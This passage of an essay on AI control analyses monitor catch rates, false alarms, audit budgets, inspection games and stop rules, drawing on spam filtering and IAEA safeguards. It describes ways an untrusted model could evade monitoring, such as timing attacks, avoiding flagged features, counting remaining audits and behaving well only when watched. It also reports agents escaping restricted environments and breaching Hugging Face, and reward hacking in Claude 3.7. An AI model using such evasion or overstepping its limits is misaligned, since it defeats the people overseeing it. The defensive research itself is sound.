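The derivation assumes that attempts are independent and that c and h stay constant. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly. Attackers change their methods, and defenders change their detectors in response. Google, for example, finds that malicious documents differ from day to day. A model might also attack only when its chances look best.

With a stop rule, the result can hold even if the rates change between attempts, because the first attempt that ends in harm or a catch determines the outcome. If a catch is at least 999 times as likely as harm on every attempt, whatever happened on earlier ones, the chance of harm is at most 0.1%. The defender therefore needs a lower limit on the ratio of c to h that holds for the model's best method of attack, not just for an average over many methods.

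Suppose there is a 1% chance that the detector can't recognize the method the model uses, and that otherwise c = 0.999 and h = 0.001. If the detector can't recognize the method, the model can keep trying until it succeeds. The total risk is then about 1.1%, nearly all of it from this case. Improving c from 0.999 to 0.9999 against methods the detector recognizes would barely change the total risk.

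The 63% figure also assumes that attempts are independent. If they are perfectly correlated, the detector has a 99.9% chance of catching every attempt and a 0.1% chance of missing them all. The risk is then 0.1% with or without a stop rule, because repeating the attempt does not improve the model's odds. Real attackers fall somewhere between independence and perfect correlation.

It is also an assumption that the first catch ends everything. A developer may not follow its stop rule every time, and even a prompt stop may come too late if many copies act together. If ten copies each make an attempt before the stop takes effect, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1%, and with 1,000 copies it is back to 63%.

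### A thousand false alarms a day

The formula counts only attacks, but a monitor has to find them among far more harmless actions. Suppose a company's AI agents take a million actions a day, one of which is an attack. If the monitor detects 99% of attacks and flags 0.1% of harmless actions, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms a day and usually one correct alarm, so only about one alarm in 1,000 will be correct.

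An alarm alone therefore can't trigger a full stop, or the company would be shutting down its model all day for nothing. With the illustrative costs above, a one-in-1,000 chance of attack is enough to justify a review or even halting the session, but a full stop requires a chance of about one in 100. If real attacks came once a year instead of once a day, there would be about 365,000 false alarms for each real attack. An alarm would then still justify a review, but not halting the session.

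The monitor is decent. An alarm raises the probability that an action is an attack roughly a thousandfold, but only from one in a million to about one in a thousand. For half of the alarms to be correct at one attack a day, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about one in a million actions.

A second check is easier to arrange. If it has the same error rates as the monitor and makes its mistakes independently, it reduces 1,000 false alarms to about one, and both checks flag the real attack 98% of the time. About half of the remaining alarms are then correct, which is more than enough to justify a full stop. The second check slightly lowers the catch rate and adds some delay. Independence is also hard to get if both checks use similar models.

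The c in h/(h + c) has to cover this whole chain. If a monitor flags 99% of attacks but tired reviewers dismiss half of those flags as false alarms, the catch rate is only about 50%.

### Gmail's rates

Mail filters largely avoid this problem because spam is so common. Kaspersky classed about 45% of email in 2025 as spam. In a million emails with that share of spam, a detector with the AI monitor's error rates would flag 445,500 spam messages and 550 good ones. Only about one in 800 of its alarms would be false, whereas 999 in 1,000 of the monitor's alarms about AI were.

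The catch rate of 0.999 in the earlier example matches Google's figure for Gmail, which is more than 99.9%. If that rate applies to all the spam Gmail handles, up to about 14 million spam messages a day still get through. A stop-on-catch defense with the same catch rate might never let an attempt through, but Google can't prevent further spam after it blocks the first message.

Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* tells each bulk sender to keep the share of its messages that users report as spam below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%. A sender permanently becomes a bulk sender once it sends about 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. If 5,000 of a sender's messages reach inboxes in a day, the limits correspond to five and 15 complaints.

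Google's penalties increase with a sender's complaint rate. A rate above 0.1% makes it harder for the sender's messages to reach inboxes. Above 0.3%, the sender also becomes ineligible for "mitigation", Google's help with delivery problems, until its rate has stayed below 0.3% for seven days in a row. In November 2025, Google began enforcing its sender requirements in general more strictly, including by temporarily or permanently rejecting messages that don't meet them.

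A spam defense can tolerate some losses, so it doesn't have to block a sender after one complaint. Even a few complaints are weak evidence against a sender, since people sometimes report newsletters they signed up for, and the sender can recover by behaving better. Blocking every sender that early would remove much of the legitimate bulk mail that Gmail's users want.

The complaint rate differs from the share of spam that Gmail misses, although both involve a figure of 0.1%. Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards* defines it as the share of a sender's messages that reach the inboxes of engaged recipients and that those recipients then mark as spam. A low rate may mean that recipients want the mail, but a bad sender can also have a low rate if Gmail already diverts much of its mail to the spam folder, because fewer people then see it in their inboxes and complain. A high rate can suddenly drop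 to zero for the same reason.

### How a better filter can leave users worse off

Raising the catch rate without blocking more good mail helps if attackers keep sending the same amount, but they may not. *Content Filtering with Inattentive Information Consumers* (Ball, Bono and colleagues, 2022) models a filter, a user and an attacker who respond to one another. The user can examine a message before trusting it, which takes time and effort. The attacker chooses how much malicious content to send and wants the user to accept as much of it as possible.

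In this model, when the amount of malicious content is fixed and the filter serves the user's interests, improving the filter never leaves the user worse off, though it may make no difference until the filter is accurate enough to be worth using. But a better filter can do harm when the attacker can choose the amount of malicious content.

When few enough of the delivered messages are malicious, examining them isn't worth the effort, so the user accepts them all. Once the malicious share passes a threshold, the user starts examining messages, and the attacker gains less from sending more. The attacker therefore sends just enough to reach that threshold. If a better filter removes more malicious messages, the attacker sends more until the share returns to the threshold.

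Suppose 1,000 good messages arrive each day and users begin to examine their mail when 5% of it is malicious. At first the filter is too inaccurate to be worth using, so the provider delivers everything. The attacker sends about 53 malicious messages, which brings the share to 5%. The provider then gets a filter that blocks 90% of malicious messages and 1% of good ones. The attacker responds by sending about 520, of which 52 get through along with 990 good messages, so the share is again 5%. Users receive almost as much malicious mail as before, and they lose ten good messages.

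The provider would do better to promise never to use the filter, but it can't make the promise credible. If the attacker expected filtering and sent only 520 messages, turning the filter off would deliver them all. If the attacker sends few messages because it expects no filter, the provider may still be tempted to use a good one. Ball and colleagues say this inability to commit is one cause of the result.

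With these numbers, raising the catch rate from 90% to 99% wouldn't help users either, because the attacker would respond by sending about 5,200 messages. Blocking fewer good messages would help. If the filter blocked only 0.05% of them, a rate Google once claimed Gmail stayed below, users would lose one good message every two days instead of ten a day.

The model assumes that users are all alike, that the parties choose once and don't adapt, and that the filter can only deliver or block a message, with no spam folder or warning label. Its result also depends on sending being free or nearly free, which fits Storm's operators well but not an attacker who researches each victim. Ball and colleagues conclude only that small improvements in filtering aren't always beneficial, and that providers should make large ones or combine them with measures such as training, which makes suspicious messages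 easier for users to examine. The result doesn't show that Gmail's users would be better off without a filter.

Under a stop rule, an attacker can't offset a better detector by making more attempts, because the next one may be the last. But people who review an AI model's actions may still check less carefully once they believe the monitor catches nearly everything.

### Detection targets for nuclear material

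Nuclear safeguards are closer to a stop-on-catch defense, because a single successful diversion could give a country material for a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear material to check that governments aren't diverting it to weapons. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction.

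The IAEA's usual detection levels are 20%, 50% and 90%, which it calls low, medium and high. It uses them to decide how many items to check. If a store holds N similar items, and a diverter would have to tamper with D of them to obtain a significant quantity, the inspectors check

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

items, rounded up, where β is the acceptable chance of missing the diversion. Suppose there are 100 containers with 1 kg of plutonium each, so that D is 8. For a 90% chance of picking at least one container that somebody has emptied, the inspectors must check 26. For 50% they need nine, and for 20% only three. If one container held the full 8 kg, D would be 1 and they would have to check 90. As with an AI attack that takes ten steps, harm that leaves many traces is much easier to detect than harm that leaves one.

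These are the chances of selecting a defective container. The chance of detection is lower if the inspectors' instruments can miss the defect.

The 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary put the usual false alarm probability at 5% or less, and the 2022 edition gives 1% as an example of the small values the agency chooses. When inspectors compare a plant's records with their measurements, they have to balance missed thefts against false alarms, much as people who run spam filters balance missed spam against blocked legitimate mail. Measurements are never exact, so a little material always seems to be missing or extra. If the error has a standard deviation of 2 kg and somebody takes 8 kg, an alarm set at 4 kg missing would detect the theft about 98% of the time and give a false alarm in about 2% of tests when nothing was taken. Setting it at 6 kg would cut false alarms to about 0.1% but detection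 to 84%. If the standard deviation were 4 kg, no setting would do well, and an alarm at 8 kg would detect only half of such thefts.

A false-alarm rate of 1% would be unworkable for the company with a million AI actions a day, because it would produce 10,000 false alarms a day. The IAEA can tolerate that rate because it runs far fewer tests and investigates a discrepancy before drawing a conclusion. In the 2001 edition, a discrepancy of at least one significant quantity counts as a "possible anomaly", which the agency has to resolve.

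Even a 90% detection level would leave a 10% chance of failure if a government were certain to try and every undetected diversion produced a weapon. The system therefore relies partly on deterrence, and the agreements behind it list deterring diversion through the risk of early detection as one of its purposes. A 50% risk of exposure might be enough to deter a government with much to lose. An AI developer has less reason to count on deterrence, because it doesn't know an untrusted model's goals or how the risk of getting caught would affect the model's behavior.

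The system's time limits have drawn the sharpest criticism. The IAEA estimates how long a prepared country would need to turn each kind of material into metal parts for a weapon. The 2001 glossary also set goals for how soon inspectors should detect a diversion, and allowed longer limits for countries where the agency had found no sign of undeclared material or activities.

| Material | Estimated time to make weapon parts | Detection goal in 2001 |
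|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| Unused compounds of these metals | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

The 2022 edition still gives the conversion times, but it defines detection time without fixed limits. The agency now sets its targets country by country.

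Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, found it puzzling that the goal for metal was a month when the country might need only ten days. He thought ten days was realistic because he estimated that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He argued that even a month would be too short for diplomatic pressure to work, and would barely give the agency's staff time to report to its governing board and the board time to report to the UN Security Council. Limited resources and resistance from member countries also kept inspections less frequent than the goals required.

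Cochran also doubted that detection would work at plants that extract plutonium from used fuel. Their measurement gaps are about 0.5% to 1% of the material they process, so a government could take a significant quantity from a large commercial plant undetected in about a month. He noted that the numbers began in 1977 as provisional guidelines from an advisory group, which didn't intend them as requirements.

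His criticism of the time limits matters for any stop-on-catch defense, because detection has to come early enough to stop the attempt. Suppose inspectors visit every 30 days and have a 90% chance of noticing that metal is missing, but a government can turn it into weapon parts in ten days. If the government takes the metal on a random day, the chance of a visit within those ten days is one in three, so the catch rate is 30%. If it takes the metal the day after a visit, the catch rate is zero. Unannounced inspections reduce the advantage of good timing, but inspectors still have only ten days to notice the loss.

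AI actions can leave much less time to stop an attack before it does harm. A reviewer who reads the previous day's logs may find 99% of attacks, but has no chance of stopping one that does its harm within a minute.

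## Setting the audit budget

Defenders in AI control and spam defense lack the resources to examine every action or message closely, so they check in layers. They run a test that uses little compute on everything, then have people or a more compute-intensive model examine the few items that look worst.

### A thousand audits for a million actions

Take again the company whose AI agents perform a million actions a day. If it costs $100 for a person to audit one action, auditing them all would cost $100 million a day. Suppose the company can afford to spend $100,000 a day, which covers 1,000 audits. If it picks the actions at random, it has a 0.1% chance of auditing any particular attack.

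Suppose an automatic screen scores every action for suspicion, at a tenth of a cent each, and the company audits the 1,000 actions with the highest scores. If 70% of attacks score that high, the chance of auditing an attack rises 700-fold, to 70%, and the screen adds 1% to the bill. The screen doesn't have to be very accurate to do this. With one attack a day, at least 999 of the 1,000 audited actions are still not attacks.

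Raising the share of attacks that people audit much above 70% by adding audits alone is expensive, because the remaining attacks look ordinary and so do a great many other actions. Suppose the 10,000 highest-scoring actions include 90% of attacks and the 100,000 highest include 99%. It may then be better to add an AI reviewer, which could examine the top 100,000 actions at ten cents each and pass the 1,000 it rates most suspicious to human auditors. If those 1,000 include 95% of the attacks among the 100,000, people would audit about 94% of all attacks.

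| Method | Share of attacks that people audit | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random audits | 0.1% | $100,000 |
| Screen, then 1,000 audits | 70% | $101,000 |
| Screen, then 10,000 audits | 90% | $1,001,000 |
| Screen, then 100,000 audits | 99% | $10,001,000 |
| Screen, AI review of 100,000 actions, then 1,000 audits | 94% | $111,000 |

These figures are illustrative, and the last row depends on the AI reviewer noticing attacks that the screen rated only mildly suspicious. But real systems do filter out this large a share of activity. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months, and that about 1,000 conversations triggered alerts serious enough to send to staff. That is about seven a day, or at most about one session in 20,000. Many of these were deliberate tests by OpenAI employees. No real conversation reached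 the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for cases such as coherent scheming.

### Leaving some audits to chance

If the company ranks actions by the screen's score and audits only the highest, it will never audit an attack that gets an ordinary score, however often the model repeats it. A model that learned which features raise the score could also avoid those features. Random audits give every action some chance of being checked.

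The chance that a random audit catches an attack is small when audits are expensive. If the company makes 100 of its 1,000 daily audits random, an attack that the screen misses has about a one in 10,000 chance of being audited. At that rate, random audits offer hardly any protection against a single attack and are useful mainly because they can reveal what the screen misses.

Random checks are more useful in a cheaper layer. OpenAI sends the next layer a random 5% of the activity that its first screen clears, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*. If the screen never flags some kind of misbehavior, a single instance has a 5% chance of further review. The chance that at least one instance gets reviewed rises to 64% after 20 instances and to over 99% after 100, though the next layer still has to recognize the problem. Random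 sampling therefore works better for finding repeated misbehavior than for stopping a single attack.

The share of audits to choose at random depends on how much the defender trusts the screen. In the last section's example, nearly all the remaining risk came from a 1% chance that the detector couldn't recognize the model's method. Auditing more high-scoring actions wouldn't reduce that risk. A defender can also skip the screen when the stakes are high enough. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI's most advanced reinforcement learning runs and its internal coding agents go straight to the second layer.

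### When another spam audit stops paying

For a mail provider, auditing a spam message is worthwhile mainly because it helps block others like it. Suppose an analyst spends 50 cents' worth of time on a suspicious message. If it belongs to a new campaign, the provider can update its filter and block another 10,000 copies, each of which would have wasted a cent's worth of somebody's time. Finding a new campaign is therefore worth $100, and an audit pays for itself if its chance of finding one is at least 1 in 200.

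The first audits of the day might find a new campaign one time in 50, which makes each audit worth $2. As analysts work down the list, they find fewer new campaigns and more copies of old ones. Once the chance of finding a new campaign falls below one in 200, the provider should stop, even though it knows it hasn't found everything.

User reports make auditing spam filters much cheaper. People read their own mail anyway, and each click on "report spam" gives the provider a small audit for free. These reports are also well targeted, since they concern messages that the filter let through. If up to 14 million spam messages a day get past Gmail's filter and recipients report one in 100, Google gets up to 140,000 free audits a day. Google can also use the reports to measure progress. It noted that users reported 35% fewer scams in their inboxes during the first month of the 2024 holiday season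 than a year earlier.

An AI developer also gets unsolicited reports, but it can't rely on them as much. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI says its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and found further incidents. That is a good result for the monitor, but it also means the employees reported no cases that the monitor missed. Users would presumably report even less if a model were trying to deceive them.

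Computing power is also part of the budget, and Gmail ran short of it in January 2026. According to Google's *Incident affecting Gmail* (2026), a temporary fault made the mail system retry failed operations so often that the extra traffic overloaded the spam checks for four hours and 53 minutes. Gmail delivered some messages unscanned, with a warning banner, and some mail arrived up to about ten minutes late. Engineers urgently added resources for detecting abuse and temporarily switched off other functions to free capacity. Google also plans to give individual anti-abuse systems more memory and computing power to handle such spikes.

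Google delivered the messages with a warning instead of holding them all until the checks recovered. This made sense because an unscanned email rarely does much harm and a missing one can matter a lot. But for an AI agent with access to critical systems, the better default is usually to wait when the monitor is down.

A developer facing irreversible harm has to base its audit budget on its cap rather than on the value of the next audit. Even with a stop rule, a 1% cap requires a 99% catch rate if every missed attempt causes harm. In the table above, only the $10 million option sends 99% of attacks to human reviewers, and that is enough only if they recognize every one in time. A developer that can't afford this has to find a better screen or give the model less access so that fewer missed attempts can cause harm.

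### OpenAI's 20%

In August 2026, OpenAI published an estimate that monitoring in its own layered system uses about 20% as much compute as running the models being monitored. The proportion varies a lot with the kind of work.

The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI didn't say how much of its computing it monitors, so the 20% figure doesn't tell us what share of its total computing goes to monitoring. If OpenAI monitored a quarter of its computing, monitoring would add 5% to the total. A spokesperson said the cost reflects internal research and OpenAI won't pass it on to customers.

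Layered review makes a figure like 20% possible. Suppose the first screen costs 1% as much as the activity it checks, and a thorough review costs as much as the activity itself. Reviewing everything thoroughly would double the total cost. With a budget of 20%, the developer can screen everything and thoroughly review 19% of it. Thoroughly reviewing a random 5% would use a quarter of the budget, which is a lot to spend on activity that doesn't look suspicious.

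The audit budget also depends on the stakes. After OpenAI determined that Astra might have critical cybersecurity capabilities, it extended its monitoring from training and evaluations to all of the model's tool use.

OpenAI also aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. It also requires the company to pay for people who are available at any hour and know enough to decide quickly.

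### The inspection game

So far we have assumed that the attacker ignores the audits. Game theorists have studied the case where the attacker responds to them, originally for arms control. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, considered an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as the seismic events that might be secret nuclear tests. von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, generalized the problem and solved it.

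In the basic game, the inspector has m audits to use over n periods, with m smaller than n. In each period, the inspector decides whether to audit while the attacker decides whether to attack. An audit always detects an attack in the same period and never detects an earlier one. The attacker sees each audit after it happens, so it knows how many are left. The game ends at the first attack. The inspector scores +1 for catching it, −1 for missing it and 0 if there is no attack, and the attacker scores the opposite.

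With two periods and one audit, the first period looks like this from the inspector's side:

| | Attacker attacks now | Attacker waits |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector audits now | +1 | −1, because no audit is left for the second period |
| Inspector saves the audit | −1 | 0, because the audit covers the second period |

A predictable inspector loses, because the attacker waits if the inspector always audits first and attacks at once if the inspector always saves the audit. Tossing a fair coin is better but not ideal, because an attacker who waits will find the audit already used half the time, for an average score of −1/2.

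Suppose the inspector audits in the first period with probability p. If the attacker attacks now, the average score is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. If it waits, the average score is −p. The inspector does best by making these equal, so that the attacker gains nothing by choosing one over the other:

2p − 1 = −p, so p = 1/3.

The average score, which game theorists call the value of the game, is then −1/3. The inspector saves the audit two times out of three because keeping it in reserve also discourages an attack in the second period.

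The same reasoning shows that the attacker should attack in the first period with probability 1/3. If both sides play this way, the inspector catches the attacker one time in nine, the attack succeeds four times in nine, and no attack happens in the remaining four. The chance of a successful attack is 44%, which is higher than the value of −1/3 might suggest.

For longer games, the value is

V = −C(n − 1, m) / [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)],

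where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m periods out of n. For two periods and one audit this gives −1/(1 + 2), or −1/3, as before. We can check three periods by hand using the two-period result. With one audit, attacking now again gives 2p − 1, and waiting gives −1 if the inspector has used the audit and −1/3 if not. These are equal at p = 1/4, so the value is −1/2, and the formula gives −2/(1 + 3). With two audits, the hand calculation gives p = 3/7 and a value of −1/7, and the formula gives −1/(1 + 3 + 3).

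#### If the attacker can come back

In von Stengel's fuller version, an attacker who succeeds can try again, and the game ends only when the attacker is caught. He gives the example of a country that diverts nuclear material a little at a time until it has enough for a bomb. The inspector should audit with the same probabilities as before, however many violations the attacker intends. This helps because an inspector normally doesn't know how many violations have already succeeded.

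In *On the Inspection Game*, Ferguson and Melolidakis model an attacker who can try again after being caught. In their example, a company with truckloads of toxic waste can pay to dispose of each load legally or try to dump it in the river. Each time the inspector catches it, the company pays a penalty and can try again the next day.

If legal disposal costs half as much as the penalty, each day's scores are equivalent to +1 for an undetected violation, −1 for a caught one and 0 for legal disposal. The inspector should then audit with probability 1/2 each day, as long as there are audits left but not enough for every remaining day. A violation today doesn't affect what the company can do tomorrow, so the inspector only has to make today's violation an even bet. With one audit for 20 days, the inspector should use it on the first day with probability 1/2. If the first violation ended the game,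 that probability would be 1/21.

With two periods and one audit, letting the attacker return after a catch lowers the value from −1/3 to −1/2. The difference is larger in longer games. The formulas of von Stengel and Ferguson and Melolidakis give these average total scores for ten periods:

| Audits for ten periods | First violation ends the game | Attacker continues until caught | Attacker returns after every catch |
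|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.82 | −4.09 | −8.00 |
| 3 | −0.48 | −1.19 | −4.13 |
| 5 | −0.20 | −0.33 | −1.23 |
| 7 | −0.04 | −0.05 | −0.13 |

An inspector who has three audits and can end the game by catching a violation does about as well as one who has five audits and can't. A stop rule can therefore replace part of an audit budget. Spam defense mostly faces attackers who return after being caught, so it needs more audits to get the same result or has to accept more losses.

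#### Attackers who don't mind getting caught

Audits deter the attacker in these games partly because a caught attacker faces a penalty beyond the failed attempt. That penalty might not deter an untrusted model. Von Stengel also solves the case in which a catch ends the game but carries no further penalty. The inspector should then choose the m periods to audit uniformly at random from all n, and a single attack succeeds with probability 1 − m/n. With 1,000 audits for a million actions, the chance of catching the attack is 0.1%, the same as for the random audits at the start of this section, and timing the audits differently can't improve on it.

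Better information can improve the chance of catching an attack without more audits. The inspector in the game doesn't know which periods look suspicious, but a real defender can screen for suspicious actions. Von Stengel suggests replacing the fixed periods with a count of "suspicious events", which is close to Dresher's seismic example. If a screen narrows a million actions to 10,000 suspicious ones and still includes nearly every attack, auditing 1,000 of those at random has about a 10% chance of catching an attack, compared with 0.1% without the screen.

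Von Stengel shows that an inspector can also gain by announcing the audit probabilities and committing to them when both sides prefer no violation to a caught one. The inspector commits to the same probabilities as in the ordinary game, and the attacker then behaves legally as long as any audits remain. With two periods and one audit, the attacker waits in the first period and attacks in the second only if the inspector has already used the audit. An attack therefore happens one time in three and always succeeds.

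In AI control, the model behaves well while audits remain, but the developer never catches an attack and so never learns that it should stop using the model. The model also benefits from being able to count the audits. A developer can prevent this by keeping the number secret, or by auditing a fixed proportion of actions indefinitely instead of setting a limited number of audits.

### Auditing before or after the act

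A developer can audit an action before it takes effect or afterward. Auditing beforehand can prevent any harm that the auditor recognizes, but the agent has to wait. If a task takes 200 actions and an automatic check adds a second to each, the task takes about three minutes longer. If a person took ten minutes to approve each action, the task would take about 33 hours longer. Holding only one action in 1,000 for a ten-minute human check adds an average of 0.6 seconds per action, although an agent whose action is held still waits ten minutes.

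Checking actions beforehand also costs more per audit. Reviewers have to be on duty whenever the agents are working, and they have to set a threshold for suspicion in advance because they can't pick out the day's 1,000 most suspicious actions before the day is over. If the threshold produces 1,500 alarms on a day when they have time for 1,000, they must either keep agents waiting or rush their reviews.

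Auditing afterward avoids these problems. Reviewers can work in batches, compare the whole day's actions and see what each one led to, which often makes its purpose clearer. The drawback is delay. *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time* (Rothenstein and Zamir, 2002) models the inspector's loss as proportional to the time between a violation and its detection. If a data leak does $1,000 of damage a minute, stopping it after 18 minutes instead of an hour saves $42,000. Faster auditing is worth paying for in such cases, but a late audit is still much better than none.

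Irreversible harm often happens all at once. An audit afterward can still lead the developer to stop using the model, but this helps only if the harm from the first successful attempt was bearable.

OpenAI's August rules let a model continue for up to an hour after the system first flagged something suspicious, which may be soon enough for an attack that takes days. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes how the company replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face breach with its newer monitoring in place. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their restricted environment, more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face. Although each check came after the action it examined, the alert would have left time to prevent the main harm.

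This recorded incident was a favorable test, since the company had already studied it when improving its monitoring. But the system also worked well in a live case that September, when a model got through OpenAI's internet restrictions during training. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the layers as a way to let people intervene before an incident escalates, but people can do that only if it escalates slowly enough.

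Mail providers run a quick filter before delivery, and users report what it missed afterward. An AI developer can choose whether to audit an action before or after it happens, based on whether anybody could undo it. The developer can let an agent edit a draft program freely and review the changes later, because it can restore the old version. Before an agent deletes the only backup or sends confidential data outside the company, somebody should check the action. Faster monitoring would make checking first practical for more actions, and SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that shorter delays could eventually let OpenAI's system do this.

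## Deciding what happens after a catch

An audit is useful only if somebody acts on what it finds. A mail provider that catches a spammer usually blocks the message, bans the sender and waits for the next attempt. A developer that catches an AI model misbehaving can go further and shut the model down, but doing so is expensive.

### Cheap replacement identities

A spammer who gets caught loses an address, a domain or an account, but these are cheap to replace, so the same person can soon be back under another name. The provider gains more from the caught message than from the ban, because the filter can learn from the message and block similar ones from any sender. The spammer then has to rewrite the message as well as change the address.

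Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analyzed the underlying problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). In their model, members of a large population meet at random, repeatedly, and can cooperate or cheat each time. Reputations attach to names, and anyone can drop a bad name for a new one, so a stranger may be a cheat who has just changed names. Cooperation can still survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established members at first. Anyone who cheats and changes names must then go through that treatment again, which removes the advantage of doing so. Honest newcomers get the same poor treatment, but Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement in their model could sustain much more cooperation.

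Mail providers impose such dues when they distrust a new domain until recipients show that they want its mail. Another option is to charge for each identity. Storm's pharmacy advertisements would have earned a little under $8 per million messages, so an address that sends 10,000 of them before the filter blocks it earns less than eight cents. A fee of ten cents per address would turn that into a loss. If the filter blocked each address after 1,000 messages, a fee of one cent would be enough, so faster detection can make up for a lower fee.

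Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee also keeps out honest people who would gain only a little from joining. They suggest a third option, a free identity that its owner can't replace with a new one, with encryption to protect the owner's privacy. Neither a fee nor a permanent identity would have done much against Storm, which sent its mail from other people's computers.

### One set of weights

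Spammers can keep replacing the addresses they lose. A developer can stop every copy of an AI model at once by locking away its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds, because every copy runs on them. The model then can't come back as a spammer would with a new account, unless a copy has already escaped from the developer's computers.

Because the copies share weights, one catch is also evidence about all of them. Suppose a developer catches one attempt in 10,000 sessions of a certain kind. The developer can reasonably guess at first that any copy has about a one in 10,000 chance of making an attempt in each such session. If the copies run a million of these sessions a month, the developer should expect about 100 attempts a month. Ending the session where the first attempt was caught would do almost nothing to prevent the others.

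A catch is evidence of a tendency, but it doesn't prove that every copy of the model will do the same. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that saw what others were doing during the July breach and refused to take part. In later tests, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT.

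That could justify stopping a model only in the setting where it misbehaved, if the setting caused the misbehavior. It would be a poor reason to keep using a model that was hiding its aims, because such a model would also behave better in some settings than in others. It might behave best wherever it expected to get caught.

Stopping every copy of a model also stops the developer's own work with it. After the July breach, OpenAI paused its strongest models in research clusters for jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then decided job by job what could resume, with safety and alignment research among the first priorities. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research".

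Shutting down a model after a catch could become more disruptive, because OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If the monitors run on the same weights as the model they monitor, a full shutdown disables them too. A developer that wants the option of shutting down one model needs monitors that can keep working without it.

### What a stop rule has to settle

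If people promise only to stop after "serious misbehavior", they are left to argue about what that means while the model is still running. A usable stop rule specifies at least five things in advance. The examples here are illustrative.

| What the rule must settle | Too vague | Clear enough to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed | "Serious misbehavior" | A reviewer confirms that an agent went beyond its permissions, whatever the reason |
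| Scope | "Affected systems" | The session at once, and every copy with similar access after confirmation |
| Who decides | "Leadership" | Any reviewer on duty may stop the model, and a named committee may restart it |
| Speed | "Promptly" | Within five minutes of confirmation, and automatically if nobody responds |
| Conditions for restarting | "When we are confident" | The model passes named tests, and somebody outside the project approves |

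Defining the evidence by what the agent did, as the US guidance on control incidents does, can prevent months of argument about a model's motives. A wider stop also needs stronger evidence, as in the earlier table of responses.

Before the July breach, OpenAI had already committed in writing to halt development under certain conditions. As Fortune (2026) reported that month, OpenAI promises in its Preparedness Framework to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the Critical level until it has specified safeguards and security standards adequate for that level. The commitment depends on a model's capabilities, so catching a less capable model misbehaving would not trigger a halt. Read literally, the framework also requires OpenAI only to specify the safeguards and standards before resuming, although another passage requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during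 development.

Under the framework, an advisory group of company leaders makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. This process may suit a choice that takes weeks, but somebody must be able to act alone when an alert comes in the middle of the night. After the July breach, OpenAI promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

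It makes sense to let many people stop a model and only a few restart it, since a mistaken stop usually wastes some hours of work, while a mistaken restart puts the attacker back where it was before the stop. The people who approve a restart also shouldn't have projects of their own waiting for it.

If the response to a catch has to be fast, it may need to happen without waiting for a person. Infobae's *Todos piden un botón para apagar la IA* (2026) reports that US senator John Kennedy compared his proposed AI off switch to the cord on a jet ski, which cuts the engine if the rider falls off. Infobae adds that an automatic brake also responds to false alarms, but requiring a person to trigger it limits the brake to that person's speed.

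A developer can use both, by automatically pausing each suspicious session for ten minutes while somebody looks, then having people decide on anything longer or wider. In the earlier example, a monitor raised 1,000 false alarms a day and halting a session for a day cost $10,000, so automatic day-long halts would cost $10 million a day. If the cost is proportional to time, ten-minute pauses would cost about $70 each, or about $70,000 a day.

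Lawmakers may set some of these terms. Infobae reports that Julie Menin, the leader of New York's City Council, proposed requiring an off switch in every AI system sold in the city, with fines of $25,000 per case. The fine would apply to each agent in a swarm, so 1,000 copies acting together could lead to $25 million in fines. That would give developers a strong reason to stop all the copies early. The proposal wouldn't settle when a model may run again, a decision that belonged to OpenAI alone during its September pause.

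### Finding the cause and training again

After catching a model misbehaving, a developer can look for the reason, undo the training responsible and try again, rather than give up the model or let it carry on. In 2025, Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* made this the center of a safety plan, named after the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter.

Under the plan, the developer audits a model several times during training, using many largely independent methods. These include interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behavior. When an audit turns up a warning sign, the developer searches the training records and data for the cause, then rewinds the training to an earlier point, changes something and tries again. The developer keeps monitoring the model after release and looks for the cause of any serious warning sign.

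Sometimes the change is simple, such as correcting a faulty reward or removing badly labeled data. Partly trained versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 showed signs of reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task without doing it as intended. Adjusting the training partly fixed this.

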